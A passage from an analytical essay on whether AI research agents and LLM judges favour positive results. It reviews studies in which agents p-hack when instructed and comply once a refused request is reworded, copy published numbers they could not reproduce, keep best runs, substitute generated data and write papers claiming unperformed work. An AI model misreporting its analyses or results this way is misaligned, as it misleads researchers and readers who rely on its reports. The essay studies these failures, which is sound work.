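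*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the results of papers so that they no longer supported the conclusions. In one paper, which claimed that ChatGPT was more consistent than other models, they lowered ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807. They then compared automated reviews of the original and altered versions. A good reviewer should give the altered version a lower score, but the automated reviewers generally missed such faults.

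That experiment tests whether a judge detects a contradiction, not whether it prefers positive results. To test for a preference, the researchers would have to rewrite the conclusion to match the new result, so that both versions were sound. Emerson and colleagues did this with human reviewers, but there seems to be no published version for LLM judges. It would take little work, since descriptions like those of Chopra and colleagues need only a few changed numbers and words. The descriptions should be new, because a model trained on the original paper might recognise the test.

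If a judge relies on the authors' description of their results and fails to notice contradictions, an agent can earn a high score by describing a null result as a success, even if the judge would accept null results. Lee argues that LLM reviewers may be poor at spotting flawed work because they have seen too little failed research. Lee proposes giving them examples of failures before they review, but whether this helps is unknown.

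### A judge trained on citations

Developers can also train a judge to imitate the scientific community. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one using citations, on the theory that researchers build on the work they value.

The training pairs came from a set of 2.1 million arXiv papers. Both papers in a pair were from the same subfield and had similar dates, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs. The judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and chose the paper it predicted would have more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

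Training raised the accuracy of the best judge, based on Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The judge did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. It also picked the ICLR submission with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, though these pairs contrasted some of the best-rated papers with some of the worst. Training raised its accuracy on biology preprints from 65.0% to 70.6%, even though its training data didn't include biology.

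Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator was given a highly cited paper and produced several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, used these rewards to make the generator more likely to produce the kinds of ideas that won.

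Tong and colleagues evaluated the generator by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which ideas had more potential impact. The trained generator's ideas beat the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When they used a judge without any citation training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. A generator that had learned nothing would win about half the time, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came without citation training. The generator may largely have learned to write ideas that appeal to language models. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas and that the evaluation relied on LLMs.

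They did not test whether the judge prefers positive results. It could have learned to, since abstracts usually state the main finding, and if positive papers attract more citations, favouring them would make the judge more accurate. However, 83% of the training pairs came from physics, and Bao and colleagues estimate that 73% of arXiv papers do not test hypotheses in the usual sense, so few of the pairs can have contrasted a positive result with a null one. A judge trained on psychology or medical papers would be more likely to learn this preference.

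*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) gives a reason for caution about citations in those fields. It examined papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations on average. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to those papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

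*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) also followed 98 psychology papers and found that a failed replication reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer therefore can't expect that waiting a few years before using citation counts will correct them for failed replications.

The failed papers' higher average citation count doesn't prove that training on citations would reward false findings. A few famous papers can raise an average substantially, but Tong and colleagues' judge learns only which paper in a pair has more citations. If a few famous papers explain the higher average, the judge would learn nothing about replication from most pairs. A developer could test this by giving the judge pairs of papers from replication projects, one that replicated and one that failed, and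 counting how often it picks the one that failed.

### A judge trained on experts' ratings

Bao and colleagues trained a reward model, based on Qwen3-14B, on scientists' opinions instead of citations. Each scientist in their survey had rated up to five machine-written hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The team turned the ratings into pairs and trained the model on them with the Bradley–Terry formula, adding a term that gave more weight to larger differences in rating.

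When comparing two hypotheses, the biology version agreed with the scientists 69% of the time on which was more novel, 62% on which was more feasible, and 67% on which was more probable. The best general-purpose reward model agreed 49%, 53% and 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. So training on ordinary chatbot preference data did not teach that model what scientists value in a hypothesis.

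Independent reviewers at 46 conferences agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. Bao and colleagues conclude that their model exceeds this rate, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers and the model judged short hypotheses.

The survey also asked scientists how willing they would be to pursue each hypothesis, and their rating of its probability mattered most. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.13 for a point of feasibility and 0.12 for a point of novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own.

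A preference for probable ideas could raise the ratings of null hypotheses, since the absence of an effect is often the more probable outcome, but a preference for familiar ideas would lower them, because few scientists propose nulls. The reward model probably learned little about either tendency, because the models that wrote the hypotheses almost never proposed nulls. If those models proposed nulls at the rates Bao and colleagues measured, the 25,139 sets of ratings probably covered fewer than 100 of them.

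Reviewers seem to have different preferences when they judge work they won't have to do themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at less than 0.1 with feasibility. In *FARS* (2026), people reviewed 140 papers by an automated research system, and their overall ratings correlated more strongly with the size of the contribution (0.74) than with the soundness of the work (0.65).

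The question a developer asks experts could therefore matter as much as the choice of experts. When Bao and colleagues trained reward models on novelty ratings alone, the models picked the more feasible hypothesis only 41% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. An agent trained against such a model would have no incentive to propose feasible studies.

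## Whether agents p-hack when they analyse data

An agent that preferred positive results would look for them in a dataset even if nobody asked it to. The job-support trial can't show whether agents do this, because its prompt asked for a compelling finding. Other researchers have kept the data and question fixed and changed only the request, from a neutral instruction to open encouragement to find support for a hypothesis. If agents p-hack under the neutral instruction, they may have inherited the practice from published science, but if they do it only when asked, obedience is the better explanation.

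### Requests for a significant result

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data from four published political science studies with null or near-null results. Each prompt described the research in one of two ways and applied one of four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, study, description and pressure. P-hacking is easy to spot in studies with null results because an agent that hunts for significance will usually have to report a larger effect than the published one.

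According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts, and even when the prompt asked outright for a significant result. They refused that request, calling it scientific misconduct. When it was reworded in one particular way, however, both agents complied and searched systematically through specifications.

This inflated the estimates more when the research design allowed more freedom. In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, so adding or dropping a control variable usually changes the estimate very little. If a study compares cities that adopted a policy with cities that did not, the estimate can depend heavily on which cities and controls the analyst includes, so an agent searching for significance has a wider range of estimates to choose from.

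The refusals suggest that the models have learned from criticism of p-hacking as well as from papers that contain it. But an agent can refuse to p-hack only if it recognises that the user is asking for it. A request for "one compelling, defensible finding" does not sound like misconduct, and models newer than those in Asher and colleagues' study responded to it with false positives in at least half of the simulated trials.

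### Estimates and verdict

So far, p-hacking has meant changing the analysis until the numbers look better. An agent can also leave the numbers unchanged and draw a conclusion that they do not support.

Suppose researchers test a job-support programme on six outcomes, and two improve significantly. Two analysts could agree on all six estimates, yet one might conclude that the programme works and the other that the evidence is too weak to say. An analyst can limit this freedom of interpretation by writing down a rule in advance, for example that the programme counts as successful only if at least four of the six outcomes improve significantly.

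Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*) that researchers should test agents separately for bias in estimates and bias in verdicts. A common check for p-hacking is to plot the estimates from many specifications and look for signs of selection. That check would miss an agent that ran every analysis honestly and then misdescribed the results.

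Agents can also draw the wrong conclusion when nobody is pushing them towards a particular one. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of Jessica's own papers and vary the main analytic decisions. The agent worked quickly, but it summarised the results by the share that were significant. That share has no clear meaning, because the specifications are not a random sample of anything. An agent could raise it without adding any evidence, by adding ten small variations on one specification that happened to be significant.

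To measure both kinds of bias, Alizadeh and colleagues had AI agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already tested this with the same data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each did the task 20 times under each of three prompts, with no memory of earlier runs.

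In every run, the agent first wrote a plan. It then analysed international survey data on whether people think the government should be responsible for six things, including jobs, health care and housing. Finally, it had to conclude that the data supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it.

### Results under a neutral prompt

The table compares the estimates from the neutral runs with those of 20 human teams that Alizadeh and colleagues drew at random. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages.

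| Analysts | Estimates | Significant, for the hypothesis | Not significant | Significant, against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, so a typical run had around ten significant estimates that supported the hypothesis. An agent seeking a positive result could have reported any of them as its main finding. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in only 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3 of its 20. Of the 72 human teams, 8 reached that conclusion.

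The agents also planned checks that the sampled human teams had not mentioned in their plans. In 18 of its 20 plans, Claude Code proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, to see whether the result depended on a single country. In 11, it set out a rule for reaching the verdict. The model may have learned these habits from careful papers, but the prompt also asked for sensitivity analyses.

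In the table, Claude Code's significant estimates favoured the hypothesis by five to one, whereas the human teams' were almost evenly split. Claude Code may have chosen specifications that leaned towards the hypothesis, or its specifications may have picked up a small real effect. We can't tell which from this comparison, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration here. Either way, Claude Code's estimates were tiny, with support falling by an average of 0.008 standard deviations.

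A bigger problem is that the prompt was not very neutral. It told the agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, and asked them to test whether this null finding was robust. It also required a plan before any analysis, told them to report failed models, and forbade them to tune the results. A tendency to please the user would have favoured reporting a null. The runs show that both agents can follow the rules of careful research when a prompt supplies them, but they don't show what the agents would do without those rules.

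### A belief and an instruction

The second prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who therefore favours tougher immigration laws. Opinions like this seem to have slightly influenced the human teams. The estimates of teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013 standard deviations, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

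Both agents' average estimates hardly changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Alizadeh and colleagues treat these increases as noise, which they may be, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. For Claude Code, the increase was 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −8 to 38. In one run, the agent weakened its rule to count the direction of the estimates, then declared support at a p-value of exactly 0.050.

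The third prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. This had a much larger effect on Claude Code's verdicts than on its estimates:

| Agent and prompt | Runs that supported the hypothesis | Estimates significantly for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, told to confirm | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
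| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, told to confirm | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code changed its methods. For example, the share of its models that controlled for a country's type of welfare state fell from 65% to 25%. But the new specifications gave much the same results as the old ones, and the agent reached the conclusion it had been asked for by describing those results differently.

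Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules, but by their own counts, missing rules seem to explain little of it. Under the instruction to confirm, 12 of Claude Code's 20 plans had no rule for deciding the verdict, and at least 10 of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. Nine of the neutral plans also lacked a rule, but only two of those runs supported the hypothesis. At that rate, three more plans without a rule would add about one supporting verdict, whereas the actual increase was 16.

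Runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis more often. In total, 18 runs supported it, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 with a rule in the neutral condition. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two, which suggests that the agent often wrote a rule and then ignored it. A rule in the plan therefore offers little protection unless somebody checks that the agent applied it.

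In one run, Claude Code found that 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, then used this as its reason for declaring the hypothesis supported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because they came from the same surveys and largely the same countries. If one was too low by chance, the others probably were as well.

Codex mostly kept to its original verdict, and Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the instruction did not influence its choice of specifications. I doubt their figures can show this. The share of Codex's estimates that went significantly against the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, as selective analysis would produce. The confidence intervals overlap, so the fall could also be due to chance.

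### More models and datasets

Two agents and one dataset are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs by four other models (two versions of Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen). The models tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate in each case, so the models could not switch to a different outcome.

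The prompts were of five kinds. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, and one described it as implausible. The other two told the model to look for support for the hypothesis: one kept it within conventional practice, and the other openly encouraged p-hacking-style exploration.

As with the immigration data, beliefs mattered much less than instructions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference to how often the models supported it. The rate of support differed by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for programming between the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and the one that encouraged p-hacking. All four models moved in the same direction, so users cannot count on the refusals that Asher and colleagues saw.

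In this experiment, the instruction changed the statistics as well as the verdicts. In the red-card and programming data, p-values were lower under the two prompts that asked for support, but they were not clearly lower in the television data. Claude Code's stable estimates on immigration may therefore reflect that dataset, or that model, more than how agents behave in general.

Bertran and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models they tested, read the full record of every run and reject those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of the runs with neutral prompts and 57% of the runs with prompts that encouraged p-hacking. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it, partly because an agent can make a biased choice among reasonable specifications without taking any single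 step that a reviewer would call wrong.

The neutral runs often disagreed, even though they had the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. Human teams disagree too. When 29 teams analysed the red-card data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. But coordinating that many teams takes months, whereas one researcher can run an agent ten times in an afternoon.

A user can p-hack without any help from the agent by running it repeatedly and picking a favourable report. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs. At that rate, a researcher who ran it ten times would have a 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> = 65% chance of getting at least one report in favour. Even if the agent wrote that report in good faith, with a plan and a full list of its tests, a reader would have no way of knowing about the other nine runs.

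### Admitting that a result cannot be reproduced

Agents also check other people's findings, where the easy answer is that the original was right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a companion study by Alizadeh and others, gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks, such as reporting a particular coefficient. Ten of the tasks needed data that were missing. For example, the shared files for a paper on cheating in surveys included the German data but not the American data. One task asked what proportion of the Americans had cheated, so the correct answer was "No Data".

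These tasks test for something cruder than p-hacking, namely whether an agent will supply a result that it could not have obtained. Each agent attempted the ten tasks three times under three conditions:

| Materials and prompt | Claude Code, correct out of 30 | Codex, correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 30 | 30 |
| Data, code and the published paper | 19 | 27 |
| The same, with a prompt to favour results close to the paper's | 21 | 18 |

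The prompt does not seem to have caused Claude Code's errors in the last row, since the agent made slightly more errors with the paper alone. Codex did worse with the prompt, but ten tasks are too few to reliably estimate by how much.

When the agents were wrong, they tended to take the missing number from the paper. An agent with a published result in its context can therefore copy that result instead of checking it, regardless of what the model learned in training. If the result is a false positive, the agent's report that it "reproduced" the finding falsely reassures readers.

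The same prompt also helped on the tasks that could be done. Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks rose from 65% with the paper alone to 74%, mainly because it gave up less often when code failed to run. Pressure to reach a known answer made it more persistent, which does harm when that answer can't be obtained.

### Errors in both directions

Most of these experiments pushed agents towards positive results. An agent that simply does what it is told should be just as willing to dismiss a real effect. Balani and Panda tested this by giving an unnamed language model a written summary of a study's results and asking it to explain them. The model ran no analyses, so only its verdict could change.

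The summaries described four situations. The first was a real effect. The second was an apparent difference caused by a confounder, the length of the responses. The third was a null result from a study large enough to be informative, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference between groups on one measure ran from −0.006 to 0.004. The fourth was a null result from a small study, where the interval ran from −0.171 to 0.024 and so did not rule out a sizeable effect.

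Each summary came with a request for a neutral description, an honest assessment, the strongest case that the findings were meaningful, or brutal criticism that gave the results no benefit of the doubt. The model answered each of the 16 combinations of summary and request 30 times, for 480 responses in total. An LLM judge then compared the responses with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the judge found that the model had drawn the wrong conclusion.

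| Data | Neutral | Honest | Case for significance | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Informative null | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Null from a small study | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

Prompting made the model doubt a real effect much more readily than it made the model claim a false one. When asked for brutal criticism, the model nearly always treated the real effect as suspect. When asked to argue for significance, it never misreported the informative null, although the judge found that its tone was not neutral in 90% of those responses. The judge found that only five of all 480 responses made a result look better than the data justified.

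The 100% figure for the small study is largely consistent with this, because most of those errors overstated the evidence against an effect. The model had been asked to find signs of an effect and usually declined to claim one, but it then described the result as a clean or credible null when the study was too small to show whether an effect existed.

Balani and Panda write that two combinations account for nearly all of the wrong conclusions, but by my count from their table, the two account for 59 of 88, or about two thirds. Most of the rest came from brutal criticism of the small study, where the model was wrong in 70% of its responses.

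These percentages are less reliable than they look. Each situation had only one summary, so all 30 responses in a cell answered the same prompt, and a different summary might have given a different result. The judge was also inconsistent. It marked 97% of the critical responses to the real effect as wrong in substance, but also marked 100% of them as changed only in tone, a label meant for responses with the right conclusion. Some of the model's doubts about the real effect could be fair, such as those about the sample size and the use of the same model as a judge in the study.

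Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for positive findings, at least in this model. A model with that preference should have complied more readily when asked to present a null result as a positive finding than when asked to discredit a real effect.

### Obedience, preference and the choice of question

In these experiments, agents p-hacked little when nobody encouraged it and a lot under some instructions. Obedience explains this better than an inherited preference does. A mistaken expectation that studies usually succeed doesn't explain the results well either, because telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible made only a modest difference.

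But the job-support trial, with its many false positives, seems to contradict this. Part of the reason is that its agents were asked for a compelling finding. Another part may be that they could choose what to write about. Alizadeh and colleagues required results for all six attitudes, and Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, so their agents could not drop a disappointing outcome and present another as the main result, the way 11 antidepressant articles did. An agent can switch outcomes like this without breaking any rule it recognises, especially if the user has asked it to explore.

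The reassuring results therefore apply mainly to agents that are given a specific question to answer. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving agents the job-support data with all nine outcomes and asking them to report on the trial, without asking for a compelling finding. If they still led with false positives, the request for a compelling finding could not be the reason. For exploratory work, Gunsilius and colleagues warn that an agent's caution provides no statistical guarantee, and they propose correcting its p-values to account for the search instead.

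The choice of datasets may also have made the agents look more honest than they are. Some of the studies are famous, and a model that remembers the published answer can repeat it without searching for one. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents repeated the published red-card findings without analysing the data. The agents in the immigration study could search the web, although the prompt included an instruction not to consult earlier results. The programming trial is better evidence because it was too recent for the models to have learned much about it. In that trial, too, instructions had a far larger effect than beliefs.

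The agents also differed too much to be judged as a group. When both were told to confirm the immigration hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 runs and Codex in 5. Codex may be less likely to follow such instructions, or it may have interpreted the request for defensible analyses more strictly. Testing one model, or even one version of a model, doesn't reliably predict how the next will behave.

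Finally, the agents in these experiments received no reward for significant findings, so the experiments can't show what an agent would do after training that rewarded them. But users write the prompts, and their careers can depend on publishing. If an agent does what its user asks, that incentive can bias its findings even if the model has inherited no bias.

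## What agents report when they run whole studies

An agent that runs a whole study has more chances to favour a good result than one given a fixed dataset and question. It can choose an easy test, repeat an experiment and keep the best run, or drop an idea before writing anything down. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where a positive result usually means a new method beats the best existing one. Papers in that field often contain no p-values, so selective reporting takes forms other than p-hacking.

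### Choosing the test and the winner

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems prominent at the time, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task so that the models could not recall published answers. Each item was a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule either accepted or rejected. For example, a rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which strings the rule would accept.

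In the first test, each system chose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate its method. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in random order, but the prompt gave the best existing score on each one, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when Luo and colleagues removed the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice.

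The AI Scientist may not have been trying to secure a positive result. An easy dataset produces a high score but leaves little room to beat an already high record. Both systems also chose their datasets before running any experiments, so they weren't hiding bad results.

In the second test, the systems could report either or both of two equally valid measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues corrupted some of the test labels so that one measure would look worse, which gave the systems a reason to report only the better one. They found no sign that either system did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory again followed the order of the list. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the worse score. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead.

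Some shortcuts did inflate the results. In another test, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items at random, so a sound method should not have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, and it sometimes did not mention this in its papers.

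The strongest evidence of selective reporting came from how the systems chose which experiment to pursue. Machine learning researchers normally fit a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. If they also use the test data to choose the best version, its score is partly luck. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is scored on a separate test set of 1,000 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/1000), or 1.45 percentage points. The best of the five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average, or 1.7 points. With 50 methods, the average error rises to 3.3 points.

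Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing them so that the experiment with the best validation score also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The part of each system that scores experiments chose a winner 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the reversed ones:

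| System | Chose best on validation, original | Chose best on validation, reversed | Chose worst on validation, original | Chose worst on validation, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same experiments both times. But the system's design alone could explain the selection, because the developers gave the scoring step access to the test results and asked it to find the most promising experiment. The selection therefore doesn't show that the models learned a preference for good results from published papers.

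Readers would struggle to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues asked an LLM to identify the flawed projects in a set where half were flawed. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### False improvements

Newer agents also keep their best runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of InnovationEval, a test of AI research ability by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the selection that went beyond the task. The agents' selective reporting is harder to excuse as ignorance than anything Luo and colleagues found,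 although the task did ask for improvements.

An agent can also wrongly conclude that it has found an improvement. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses the logs of earlier runs, including eight in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. When an agent judged that an experiment had produced an improvement, the result actually beat the best so far only 16% of the time. When it saw no improvement, it had missed a real one just 1% of the time. Later experiments built on 91% of the supposed improvements and 20% of the results the agent considered failures.

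An unbiased agent could also produce these figures, even though they look like optimism. The arithmetic is the same as for Ioannidis's share of true findings. If 50 of 1,000 experiments are real improvements, and the agent correctly judges 80% of the improvements and 80% of the failures, only 40 of the 230 improvements it claims, or 17%, will be real. Of the 770 experiments it rejects, ten, or 1.3%, will be real improvements. So the agents' errors may come from noisy measurements and a low success rate, without any preference for good news. Repeating an experiment before building on it would remove many of these errors.

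### Papers that don't match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write a sound follow-up to an existing paper. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, helped choose 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, they proposed a new question and listed the conditions a good answer would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every question, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

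An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each paper against the agent's code and logs. It assessed whether the work was honest, complete, and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the honesty check. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent on six, and the Claude Opus 5.5 agent on four. The other six agents never passed it.

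One violation was enough to fail a paper, and many violations were unrelated to making the result look better. The table counts the papers with each kind of problem. The last column is a rough guess at who benefits, because the judge did not record this.

| Problem | Papers, out of 135 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code differ | 90 | Could help or hurt the result |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Could help or hurt the result |
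| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 | Makes the study look more thorough |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 | Usually raises the new method's score |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Usually makes the finding look stronger |
| Misreported results for the existing method | 15 | Can make the new method look better |
| Agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 | Invents the result |

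The problems most likely to make a finding look better than it is are much rarer than mismatches between the paper and the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed the judge's decisions and found the same pattern in its individual checks. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they matched the code, but only 8% of those on honest treatment of existing methods and 5% on selective reporting. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

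Errors like these make a study look more thorough than it was, but they need not come from a wish to impress. An agent that writes its paper from the original plan will describe everything it meant to do. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but its program ran them at only one. The model then compared the completed runs with the program's list instead of the plan, and concluded that all 41 were finished. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient checking in 58.

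### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also sampled numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the agent's files. Of the 211 numbers that were results, 158 came from the experiment the paper described, 47 came from somewhere else, and six had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place.

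For example, one paper reported the result of a single run as the average of three runs. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method that belonged to the competing unconstrained method. The second mistake probably made the paper's result look better, but the labels record only where each number came from, not whether a mistake improved the result.

Counting how many of the 47 misplaced numbers make the paper look better would help separate poor record-keeping from a bias towards good results. If the agents were merely careless, about half should make it look better and half worse. If 31 or more made it look better, chance would be an unlikely explanation, at least if the mistakes were independent.

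The number of papers that fail also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on honesty, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's models, so those models' high scores don't seem to depend entirely on having an OpenAI judge.

Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the individual honesty criteria, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, met 90.4%. Both presumably learned from much the same scientific literature, so the literature is unlikely to explain most of the older model's failures.

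The benchmark can also penalise an agent for reporting failure. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it, and worse again on three new materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote a paper that acknowledged these shortcomings. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early because the agent had not met the scientist's targets. That may be fair as a test of ability, but the agent did report its disappointing result.

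### How agents respond to failed ideas

Agents have dropped attractive claims even when the prompt encouraged ambition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each spent six days on the question behind an unpublished paper. The prompt told them they would be assessed by the standards of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the 12 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick.

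The first agent studied how to control the character traits that a language model displays. It planned to show that traits would carry over to behaviour outside the training examples, but dropped this claim after an early null result. It then reproduced the null result on several models. Later, it compared its method with a rival under the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. On the last day it ran a nine-hour experiment with a new method, which failed, and recorded the failure.

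The second agent was supposed to design a detector for data that differ from what a model was built to handle. It tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the human researchers called this inference "a huge leap", and the agent's own reviewing program had raised the same objection. The agent responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and it finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent.

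A test on another model briefly seemed to contradict the second agent's negative conclusion, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to check, but checking only the results that contradicted its paper would bias it in favour of the null. We can't tell from one episode whether it did that.

The human researchers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had to submit something and had no option to report that they had made no progress, so a negative paper may have been the only honest paper they could write. This limits what the study can show about how they value null results. But an agent with a strong preference for positive findings would probably have spent more of its budget looking for them. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in a negative report.

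### A community of 936 agents

Two questions are too few to show how often agents report failure, but a much larger experiment gives a rate. According to Maier (2026), Ahmad and colleagues ran a community of 936 agents for twelve weeks in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. People in 35 laboratories provided the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted 936 studies on a shared preprint server, discussed them in chat rooms and reviewed one another's work. In most studies, they trained or examined fairly small language models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

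The community's rules gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and other agents cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In Fanelli's sample of papers by human researchers, 84% reported full or partial support.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly retracted or revised claims before publication, 32 times in all. One agent withdrew a paper after discovering that its benchmark's answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

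The equal citation rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because agents may have cited papers more or less at random. Chains of citations in the community were no deeper than random citing would produce. Agents citing at random would cite positive and negative results equally often, whatever they thought of the results. Citation rates would be better evidence if agents cited reliable papers more than unreliable ones.

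### Why so few hypotheses had support

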